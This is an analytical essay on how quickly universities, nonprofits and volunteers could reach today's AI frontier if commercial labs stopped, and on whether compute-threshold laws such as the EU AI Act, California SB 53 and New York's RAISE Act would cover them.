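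*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that leading labs never had much advantage in pretraining data, because most of it came from the public internet. That is true of the raw text, but choosing and cleaning it takes skill and many experiments. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open-weight releases included the full recipe for its data, which suggests that developers think the recipe is worth protecting.

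Mathlib is more specialised, and outsiders made nearly all of it. It is a library of more than 200,000 theorems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Hundreds of contributors, many of them academic mathematicians, have built it since 2017. Lean began at Microsoft, and a nonprofit organisation now develops it.

A proof in the Lean language can use only statements that somebody has already defined or proved. To prove something about prime numbers, an AI system may need facts about integrals, infinite sums and complex numbers. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains many of these facts, along with examples of how to write proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to check its attempts during training, and in 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have since used Lean and Mathlib to prove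 much harder theorems.

The model finds the proof, which Mathlib can't do. But Lean checks only that a proof follows from the definitions it uses, so if someone defined prime numbers incorrectly, a proof could pass the check and still be about the wrong thing. Mathlib's contributors have spent years choosing definitions that match what mathematicians mean and fit together across many subjects. Companies' models can now write large amounts of Lean, so a company could probably replace much of Mathlib, but it would still need mathematicians to check the definitions.

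### Is this capability borrowed?

Much of what outsiders do with AI depends on companies continuing to release or rent out their models. OpenClaw improved each time its users switched to a better model, but its contributors had no part in training those models. Companies can also change the terms, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it stopped letting subscribers use their ordinary Claude allowance with OpenClaw and similar tools. Subscribers then had to pay extra or choose another model for those tools.

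New open-weight releases aren't guaranteed. Meta once made the leading open-weight models, but its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, is available only through an API, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models but kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen 3.6 Plus.

Company models increasingly write even the software around a model, called scaffolding. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the smaller GPT-5.4 mini improved far more with scaffolding written by stronger models than with scaffolding it wrote itself. Some of the gain came from exploiting regular patterns in the test, so it may not carry over to ordinary work. But someone who lost access to the stronger models would also lose a good way to get scaffolding for weaker ones.

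Nobody can recall published weights, so outsiders keep the capability of models they have already downloaded. They still depend on companies for rented models and for future improvements.

Keeping the largest models running costs more than most individuals could pay, though a university or nonprofit could afford it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Holding them in memory requires 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. At $3 an hour per chip, that costs about $470,000 a year, and serving many people would cost more.

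Many tasks don't need a model that large. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared GPT-5 with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on 30 tool-use tasks. Both completed about 60%, and the Gemma model, running on a desktop Mac, cost about a fifteenth as much per completed task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. People can run such models without renting hardware, using programs such as llama.cpp.

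The same permanence makes dangerous abilities difficult to withdraw. AISI points out that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards and run it where its developer can't monitor it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked six recent versions of Firefox, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 in computing. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, has no way to recall it.

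## How far would outsiders get if commercial labs stopped?

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about how companies might slow frontier development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of progress in pretraining as a first step towards shared safety measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's record. As Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal, each company would stop at a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue.

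If companies stopped, universities, nonprofits, governments and volunteers could carry on. How long a halt would delay AI progress depends partly on how soon they caught up to where the companies had stopped. Suppose that every commercial lab stops training more capable models tomorrow but keeps selling its existing ones, and that outsiders continue from the published papers, code and weights, which remain available.

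### A model with four inputs

A short formula gives a first estimate:

years to today's frontier = ln(compute gap) ÷ (ln algorithmic gain + ln hardware gain + ln budget growth)

- The compute gap is the training compute of the largest current models divided by what an outside project can now use for one run.
- The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given capability each year.
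- The hardware gain is the yearly increase in computing power per dollar.
- Budget growth is the yearly increase in the project's spending, so 1 means a flat budget.

The formula uses natural logarithms (ln) because the gains multiply. If methods improve threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, a project on a flat budget closes the gap by a factor of 3.9 a year. The gap is roughly 1,000 between Ai2's best model and the largest training runs of 2026, and between the largest volunteer run and Grok 4. A gap of that size falls to 256 after one year and 66 after two, and closes after 5.1 years.

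This answer assumes that methods would keep improving as fast as they do now, when companies do most of the research. Academics produced about a fifth of the methods in Barnett's count. If algorithmic progress slowed to a fifth of its current rate, measured in logarithms, methods would improve each year by a factor of 3^(1/5), or about 1.25, instead of 3, and the wait would be 14.3 years.

A well-funded public project would start much closer. With a 25-fold gap, it could already afford a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $83 million at $3 per chip-hour. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer could complete the run in about 50 days. The project would need 2.4 years to close the gap if algorithms improved at the full rate, and 6.7 years if they improved at a fifth of that rate.

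### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues fitted statistical models to the results of published language models. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval across their ten best statistical models ran from a halving time of 1.5 months (a 256-fold yearly gain) to one of 17.6 months (a 1.6-fold gain).

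Other methods have produced similar figures. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) removed the effect of cheaper hardware from the falling price of running open models and found a gain of about threefold a year. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' capabilities with their training compute and release dates and found about sixfold, or ninefold among models with the best methods of their time. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found only 1.6-fold when the data and model size stayed fixed.

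Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews many of these estimates. Its author, Anson Ho, guesses that the gain is around tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. He also reports a serious objection to one of his own papers, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Correcting that assumption might reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

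The table shows how much the choice matters, assuming hardware improves 1.3-fold a year and the budget stays flat. The 16-fold row uses the low end of the range for how fast followers caught up with leading models between 2023 and 2025.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Gap of 1,000, full rate | Gap of 1,000, a fifth of the rate | Gap of 25, full rate | Gap of 25, a fifth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
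| 1.6× | 9.4 years | 19.4 years | 4.4 years | 9.0 years |
| 3× | 5.1 years | 14.3 years | 2.4 years | 6.7 years |
| 6× | 3.4 years | 11.1 years | 1.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 10× | 2.7 years | 9.6 years | 1.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 16× | 2.3 years | 8.5 years | 1.1 years | 3.9 years |

The rate of algorithmic progress that outsiders can sustain affects the wait more than any other input. With a 1,000-fold gap, raising the yearly algorithmic gain from 1.25x to 10x shortens the wait by more than 11 years. Doubling the budget every year shortens it from 5.1 to 3.4 years, and stopping hardware progress entirely lengthens it from 5.1 to 6.3 years.

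Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured only progress that was available to everyone. They combined public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together that is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take about 11 years.

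Companies produced some of those public recipes, so the 1.9-fold rate is not what outsiders would achieve alone. The rate may be too low for large models, because Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and much research on model design aims to make larger runs possible. But careful data filtering may help small models more than large ones.

Some methods, such as the transformer, help mainly in large runs, so a halt could slow measured progress even if researchers kept finding new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Hardware improved about 32-fold in the same time. Outsiders' largest runs are far bigger than 10¹⁶ FLOP, but without rapidly growing budgets, outsiders would gain less from methods that work best at large scale.

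Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is small if companies compare each new model with one at most a year older. In his invented example, a company triples its training compute and measures an algorithmic gain of about 3, but testing the new methods at the old compute level gives a gain of 2.5. Using 2.5 instead of 3 would lengthen the wait from 5.1 to 5.9 years for a 1,000-fold gap. Companies haven't published the measurements needed to replace his numbers.

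### What OpenAI's pretraining record adds

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of log(1/p) over the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's scores for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase. The score, where lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, nine months bring as much improvement as about five years at the older rate.

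OpenAI's methods may have suddenly become much better, but the record alone can't show this, because a company can also lower the score with more compute or better data. The older trend may also have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training and reasoning.

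The forum user gw (2026) offers a plausible alternative explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that its president had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Once the company solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and use its much larger supply of chips all at once. The score would then fall sharply even if the rate of discovery had not permanently increased.

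Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR's researchers, who hypothesize that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. If so, a better base model would not always produce an equally large gain on the tests. Until more evidence is available, OpenAI's record justifies considering faster algorithmic rates, but not multiplying the existing estimates by seven.

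### What companies know and haven't published

Outsiders may be further behind than the compute gap alone implies, because some of the companies' methods are secret. If those methods let a company reach a given capability with a tenth of the compute that public methods require, a compute gap of 1,000 times is effectively 10,000 times. That factor of 10 would add 1.7 years if algorithmic progress continued at its full rate, or 4.8 years at a fifth of that rate.

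Companies evidently consider some of this knowledge valuable. Pachocki wrote that even publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. When METR assessed how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Globaia, Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers move faster. Neither case shows how large the advantage is, so the tenfold figure is only an illustration.

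A halt might release some of the labs' knowledge. Researchers who moved to universities or nonprofits would bring their experience of what works in large training runs, even if their old employers kept the code and data, and they would continue to have new ideas. If their work kept algorithmic progress at half its previous rate, a gap of 1,000 would take 8.5 years to close and a gap of 25 would take 4.0.

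### Catching up is easier than taking the lead

The model may be too pessimistic about reaching today's frontier, because outsiders can learn from existing AI models. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 32B with about one four-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If better methods triple compute efficiency each year, making up that difference should take five and a half years. Even if it took a year and a half, outsiders' compute efficiency must have improved about 56-fold a year relative to the leader's.

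That is close to the top of the 16- to 60-fold range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The study left out many company models because outsiders don't know their training compute, and its author expects that this made the estimate too low. But these rates combine gains from better methods with gains from following more advanced models, such as through distillation.

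After a halt, outsiders would keep those benefits until they caught up with the last commercial models. The 16-fold row in the table may therefore be a reasonable guide to catching up, at least on familiar tests, but further progress would be slower.

Open weights are an even better starting point, since the best open-weight models are only about four to ten months behind the frontier. If companies' training compute grows fivefold a year and their methods improve threefold, the combined growth is 15-fold a year. At that rate, four to ten months of progress is a factor of 2.5 to 9.5.

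A project that could keep training one of these models, with as much compute as the model's developer used, would close that gap in 0.7 to 1.7 years. At a fifth of the rate of algorithmic progress, it would take 1.9 to 4.7 years. That much compute is sometimes within reach. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with slightly less compute than the Swiss team used for Apertus 1.5. The Swiss project's main disadvantage against a model like that must be in data, methods and post-training, and having Kimi's weights makes up for some of it.

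### What would happen to chips and budgets

A halt could make chips cheaper for outsiders, because companies would no longer need their largest clusters for frontier training and might rent out some of the machines. If prices fell by half and stayed there, a project with a fixed budget could buy twice as much computing. That would save six months if algorithms kept improving at the full rate, and about 17 months if they improved at a fifth of that rate.

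But the companies might find other uses for the chips. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and Astra's share of the chips used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that increases in other models' shares offset about 85% of the decline within a week. This was one company moving chips between its own projects, but a wider halt could similarly shift computing to running existing models for customers.

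In the long run, fewer orders could slow how fast hardware improves. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, higher spending accounts for the remaining 1.9-fold. Companies do much of that spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the yearly growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

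Slower hardware progress would hurt outsiders most if they were also short of new methods. At a fifth of the threefold algorithmic rate, closing a 1,000-fold gap takes 14.3 years if hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, but 31 years if hardware stops improving. Money also matters more when new methods are scarce. Doubling the budget every year would cut the 14.3 years to 5.9. Few donors could sustain that, but public computing capacity has been growing 1.8-fold a year, including the gains from better chips. At that rate, closing the gap would take 8.6 years.

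### Do chips or researchers limit progress?

The one-fifth figure is an estimate of how fast outsiders could work alone, based on their past share of ideas. Another way to estimate their speed is to look at what limits AI research. It takes researchers to design experiments and write the code, and chips to run them. If skilled people are the main limit, universities could contribute a great deal. But if it is the chips for large experiments, outsiders would slow down even if they hired many of the companies' staff.

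*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, which measures how easily one can make up for a shortage of the other. If the elasticity is high, a laboratory short of chips can compensate with more or better researchers, but if it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. In the study's baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. The estimate fell to about zero when the model accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

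Such different answers show that the available data can settle little, especially since companies disclose little about their research compute or pay. For outsiders, the right answer probably depends on the type of research. In the nanoGPT speedrun, where contestants were limited by ideas rather than chips, new inventions made training only 1.6 times faster over 22 months, or about 1.3 times faster each year. That is close to the 1.25 in the model's slow case, although *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* cautions that training such a small model may differ substantially from frontier pretraining.

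A common compromise gives both inputs some weight. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose that after a halt, outsiders had half as much research labour as the companies have now and a tenth of their research compute:

0.5^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.68 × 0.35 ≈ 0.24

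Progress would continue at about a quarter of its present speed, a little above the one-fifth figure. With a hundredth of the compute, the speed would fall to about 9% of the present one. These results depend on exponents that nobody has measured precisely, but they show why recruiting the companies' researchers would not be enough.

Recent experience inside companies offers some evidence against a strict compute limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI systems have already roughly doubled the speed of research by adding labour. Under a strict limit, the extra labour should have made little difference. He still thinks compute could become a limit later. Tadepalli estimates that AI labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%, because Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute at the same time.

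### AI systems that do research

Outsiders could use AI agents to help with research, as OpenAI does. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by the research staff. The agents could handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, though they often needed correction. More than half of the successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

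This help is expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used over $600 worth of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A nonprofit with 100 researchers would need $15 million a year to match that. Under the formula, doubling its research labour with agents would speed up progress by only 46%, from 24% of the present speed to about 35% in the earlier example. The project would still have too few chips for experiments, and the agents would need some of them.

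*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI can speed up research. More efficient models do more work on the same chips, while more capable ones take over tasks that only people could do before. If commercial labs stopped, outsiders could keep making existing models more efficient. But they wouldn't have a more capable research assistant until they trained one themselves, so they would lose much of the feedback that companies expect to speed up their own work. The paper leaves out limits on training and experimental compute, which are the limits outsiders would run into first.

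### From two years to 14

The model estimates a wait of 2.4 to 6.7 years for a well-funded public project, and 5.1 to 14.3 years for a project on the scale of Ai2 or the largest volunteer networks. Both ranges assume a flat budget and steady hardware gains. The lower figures assume that methods keep improving threefold a year, and the higher figures assume progress at a fifth of that rate. Building on a strong open-weight model could shorten the wait to around a year, while secret methods or a slump in chip development could extend it well beyond 14 years.

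These are times to reach today's frontier, which companies would have moved past by then if they had continued. At the full algorithmic rate, the well-funded project would spend the first 2.4 years of a five-year period catching up. For the remaining 2.6 years, it would advance at about half the companies' present pace, because its own compute and methods would together improve 3.9-fold a year instead of 15-fold. It would deliver about a quarter of the progress the companies would have made in those five years. At a fifth of that algorithmic rate, it would deliver none, because it would still be behind the frontier where the companies stopped. The share would be higher if the companies could not have kept increasing their compute fivefold a year.

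The inputs to this range describe a period in which companies were spending heavily and outsiders were learning from them, so the range is not a forecast. A halt would change several inputs at once, in ways that depend on its cause. If a serious accident caused the halt, donors might avoid large models altogether. If governments saw the halt as a chance to overtake the companies, one of them might pay for a frontier-scale machine, and the compute gap would then close as quickly as that government could rent or build the chips.

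## Do rules aimed at the owners of compute reach enough of the activity?

Governments that want to supervise frontier AI usually start with computing power, because few organisations own enough to train frontier models. Universities, nonprofits and volunteers mostly escape supervision because they train with so little. But if companies stopped developing frontier AI, outsiders could reach today's frontier in two to 14 years, so a rule that covers the right developers now may not cover them later.

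### Why governments start with chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control compute much more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy and share at almost no cost. They give four reasons:

- detectability: large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity;
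- excludability: a supplier can refuse to sell or rent chips to somebody;
- quantifiability: people can count chips and the operations they perform;
- concentrated supply: a handful of companies dominate chip design and manufacturing, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

A government can use these properties to find out who is training large models, to direct computing time towards research it favours, or to stop a training run it has forbidden. This is easier because five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that cloud companies already record their customers' chip-hours for billing.

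Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, to protect privacy and limit the concentration of power. They accept that this would miss some risks, because some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires. Controlling chips also gives a government little control over ideas, since even the transformer took little compute to invent.

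Few current rules apply directly to the owners of compute. American export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order also required reports on very large clusters, with a combined speed equal to about 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most current laws instead place duties on developers and use training compute to decide which ones to cover. Ansari finds that the thresholds in Europe and in Biden's order relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

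### Which outsiders the laws cover

The EU's AI Act has the broadest coverage. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The main general models from outside commercial labs, including Olmo 3, Apertus 1.5 and the Marin models, all exceed that threshold. Developers who placed these models on the EU market would have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

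Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must test the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

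The Act has no revenue test, and a "provider" can be a person, a public authority or any other body. Two exceptions help outsiders. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a release. The European Commission's *Article 53* removes most of the documentation duties if a developer releases the model under an open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and information on its use. That second exception ends once a model counts as a systemic risk.

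It is less clear whether the Act covers a free university release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that making a model available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A university that posts weights for other scientists could argue that this is not commercial activity. The argument would be weaker if a business partner were selling access to the same model.

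Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, the provider of a jointly developed model is usually the project's coordinator or the consortium itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A volunteer network with an organiser, such as Pluralis Research or Covenant AI, would therefore have a provider responsible for its model. The rules would be much harder to apply to a network with no organiser.

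People who fine-tune an existing model normally become its provider only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute. To pass that threshold with Kimi K2.5, a university would need about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. The guidelines are stricter about licences. Those with user-size limits or compulsory commercial terms do not qualify for the open-source exception, so Kimi K3's licence probably would not.

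American state laws set a higher compute threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by its developer. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments.

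Under California law, smaller frontier developers have lighter duties than large ones. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers, and publish a short report with each new model. The report covers basics such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The law's $1 million penalties apply only to large developers.

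California's revenue test counts revenue from any source. Stanford's annual revenue is many times the $500 million threshold, so it would probably count as a large developer if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, even though hardly any of its income comes from AI. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would not count as one.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two tests, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says it exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, as well as Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. Ai2 would not be exempt, because it is a research institute, not a college. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which could describe a volunteer network. An earlier version also covered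 models trained to imitate larger ones, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves out these distilled models. The governor signed the last amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028.

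In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would go further. It would require developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever their revenue, to take part in a federal testing programme before release. The Chip Security Act, another 2025 bill, would require a way to confirm the location of export-controlled chips. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

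The table shows how the main laws and proposals would treat outsiders whose models passed the compute test. It includes a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI.

| Rule | Compute and revenue tests | University | Nonprofit | Volunteer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Basic duties from about 10²³ FLOP, heavier ones above 10²⁵; no revenue test | Pure research exempt; a public release may be covered | Same as a university | Probably covered through its coordinator |
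| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Covered, with full duties if revenue is high enough | Covered, usually with lighter duties | Probably covered, with lighter duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Exempt for academic research | Covered, usually with lighter duties | Covered if its members act in concert, usually with lighter duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits for large frontier developers | Audits only if it counts as large | Audits only if it counts as large | Audits unlikely |
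| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; no revenue test | Covered if the model is for commercial use | Same as a university | Same, if someone can be identified as the developer |
| MIRI draft treaty | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring from 10²²; no revenue test | Covered | Covered | Covered |

At present the exemptions matter less than the thresholds. Apertus 1.5 used about 70% of the compute that would trigger the EU's presumption and about 7% of the threshold in the American laws. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, used about 5% of the EU threshold. OpenEuroLLM could produce the first European public model to pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the project used most of its computing time on a single model.

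The thresholds also miss some strong company models. Kimi K2.5 is well below the EU's threshold, and by Anthropic's account most of its 2026 Claude models do not exceed California's. Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer if any of its models exceeds California's threshold, but the duties specific to frontier models would not apply to the models that don't exceed it.

Governments are the actors outside commercial labs most likely to reach the frontier, but US state AI laws barely cover them. New York's definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that it excludes government bodies, and both New York and California exclude risks from lawful activities of the federal government. If the Department of Energy trained a frontier model on its planned Solstice machine, these laws would probably not apply. The EU AI Act includes public authorities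 in its definition of a provider, but makes exceptions for defence and national security.

### The argument for high thresholds

Supporters of high thresholds argue that dangerous general abilities tend to appear first in the models that use the most compute, and that the companies training those models can afford to test them. Smaller developers reach the same abilities later, when testers know what to look for, so a rule that covers only the leaders can protect the public without burdening thousands of researchers. California's legislature took this view, wanting to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but recognised that such companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

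Closed models' lead in cyber abilities supports the first part of this argument. But open-weight models caught up within months, and they came from companies such as Z.ai, which does not need American levels of compute to match that lead. A rule with a high compute threshold can give the public warning of a new capability without covering the next developer to build it.

Better methods make this problem worse with time. If a capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, the time until somebody can reproduce it below a fixed threshold is:

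years = ln(10²⁷ ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(yearly algorithmic gain)

With a threefold yearly gain, the time is 2.1 years for California's threshold and 4.2 years for the EU's. With a tenfold gain, it is one year and two years. If outsiders worked alone and progressed at a fifth of the threefold rate, it would be about 10 and 21 years. A fixed threshold therefore loses effectiveness faster while companies are still making progress than after a halt.

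Lawmakers can lower a threshold, but in Europe the current pressure is to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned repeatedly about extreme risks from AI, also supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months. The Commission had not yet committed to a change.

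If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶, it would spend less time on unremarkable models but miss more of the efficient ones. Lowering it would do the opposite. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is a better way to catch efficient models because it depends on capability, but somebody has to test the model first. California has a slower remedy, which requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions.

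*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is more sceptical. It accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get a few leading companies talking to the government, but not as a basis for rules that impose real costs on developers. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* gives another reason for doubt, which is that progress increasingly comes from the computing power a model uses while answering. Two models with the same training compute can perform very differently if one uses far more compute to answer.

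Specialised science is the clearest gap in these rules, because outsiders do some of the best work there. All three American state laws aim at general models, and the EU's guidelines exclude most models that do only one kind of task. Biden's order had set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2, the DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, would have exceeded that threshold about twentyfold. Evo 2's developers chose to exclude viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, but no compute threshold now in force required them to.

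A lower compute threshold for biological models would close part of this gap, but it would also cover a lot of harmless work. Some useful and potentially dangerous models are so small that no practical compute threshold would cover them. For those models, governments would probably do better to check when somebody tries to make something physical, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

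### When the chips have many owners

Training over the internet seems to threaten rules aimed at the owners of compute, because a run might have no single site to inspect or owner to question. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say that policy debates often confuse distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, with decentralised training, in which many parties contribute computing power and nobody is in charge.

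Rules could be harder to enforce on a training network without a coordinator, because there might be no one able to report an incident or stop the run. When Google trains a model across four American regions, a regulator still knows which company to contact. Kryś and colleagues report that no training network had become fully decentralised by 2025, although some startups were working towards it. They estimated that startups in the field had raised about $145 million in total, far less than the $15 billion to $35 billion that a frontier programme might need.

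Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies, which can use the same methods, to stay ahead. They think export controls will remain useful because training over slow links doesn't reduce the number of chips people need.

Cloud companies or other businesses probably owned much of the hardware used in the runs so far, even though individuals had signed up. A rule that applied to those owners could reach part of a supposedly volunteer network.

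Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told the news site Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many places. The article, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, also warns that reinforcement learning could make oversight harder because it needs less communication between machines. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that registering large clusters is not enough without other measures.

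Governments can also intervene after a model has been trained, because running a large open-weight model for many users still takes specialised hardware, as Kryś and colleagues note. They would lose that option if a network could both train and run models without any central organisation. Nobody has built such a network at frontier scale, so the possibility is more a reason to watch the technology than to regulate every participant today.

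### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and that nobody knows how much compute such a system would need. If that is right, it makes little difference whether a company, a university or a government builds the system. A law that stops only companies would leave others free to reach the same capability a few years later.

MIRI therefore proposes much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and would require monitoring of training runs from 10²² FLOP. Countries would also have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The United States and China would lead the coalition. People could keep using existing models.

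These limits would cover a large part of the work done outside companies. Olmo 3 32B, Marin 32B, Marin 535B and Apertus 1.5 used more compute than the proposed maximum, and Marin Snowball and Covenant-72B would have needed monitoring. A typical academic has access to about four GPUs, too few to require registration, but two of the eight-chip servers used in the nanoGPT speedrun, sixteen chips in total, would be right at the registration limit.

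The treaty also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This is its most controversial part, but the rest depends on it. If today's strongest models need 10²⁷ FLOP, the earlier formula gives the time until a similar model fits under the treaty's limit:

ln(10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 6.3 years

If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to a fifth of its present rate, the limit would last about 31 years. This is a good reason for the treaty not to rely on a cap alone, especially since Barnett found that caps by themselves would probably not slow innovation dramatically.

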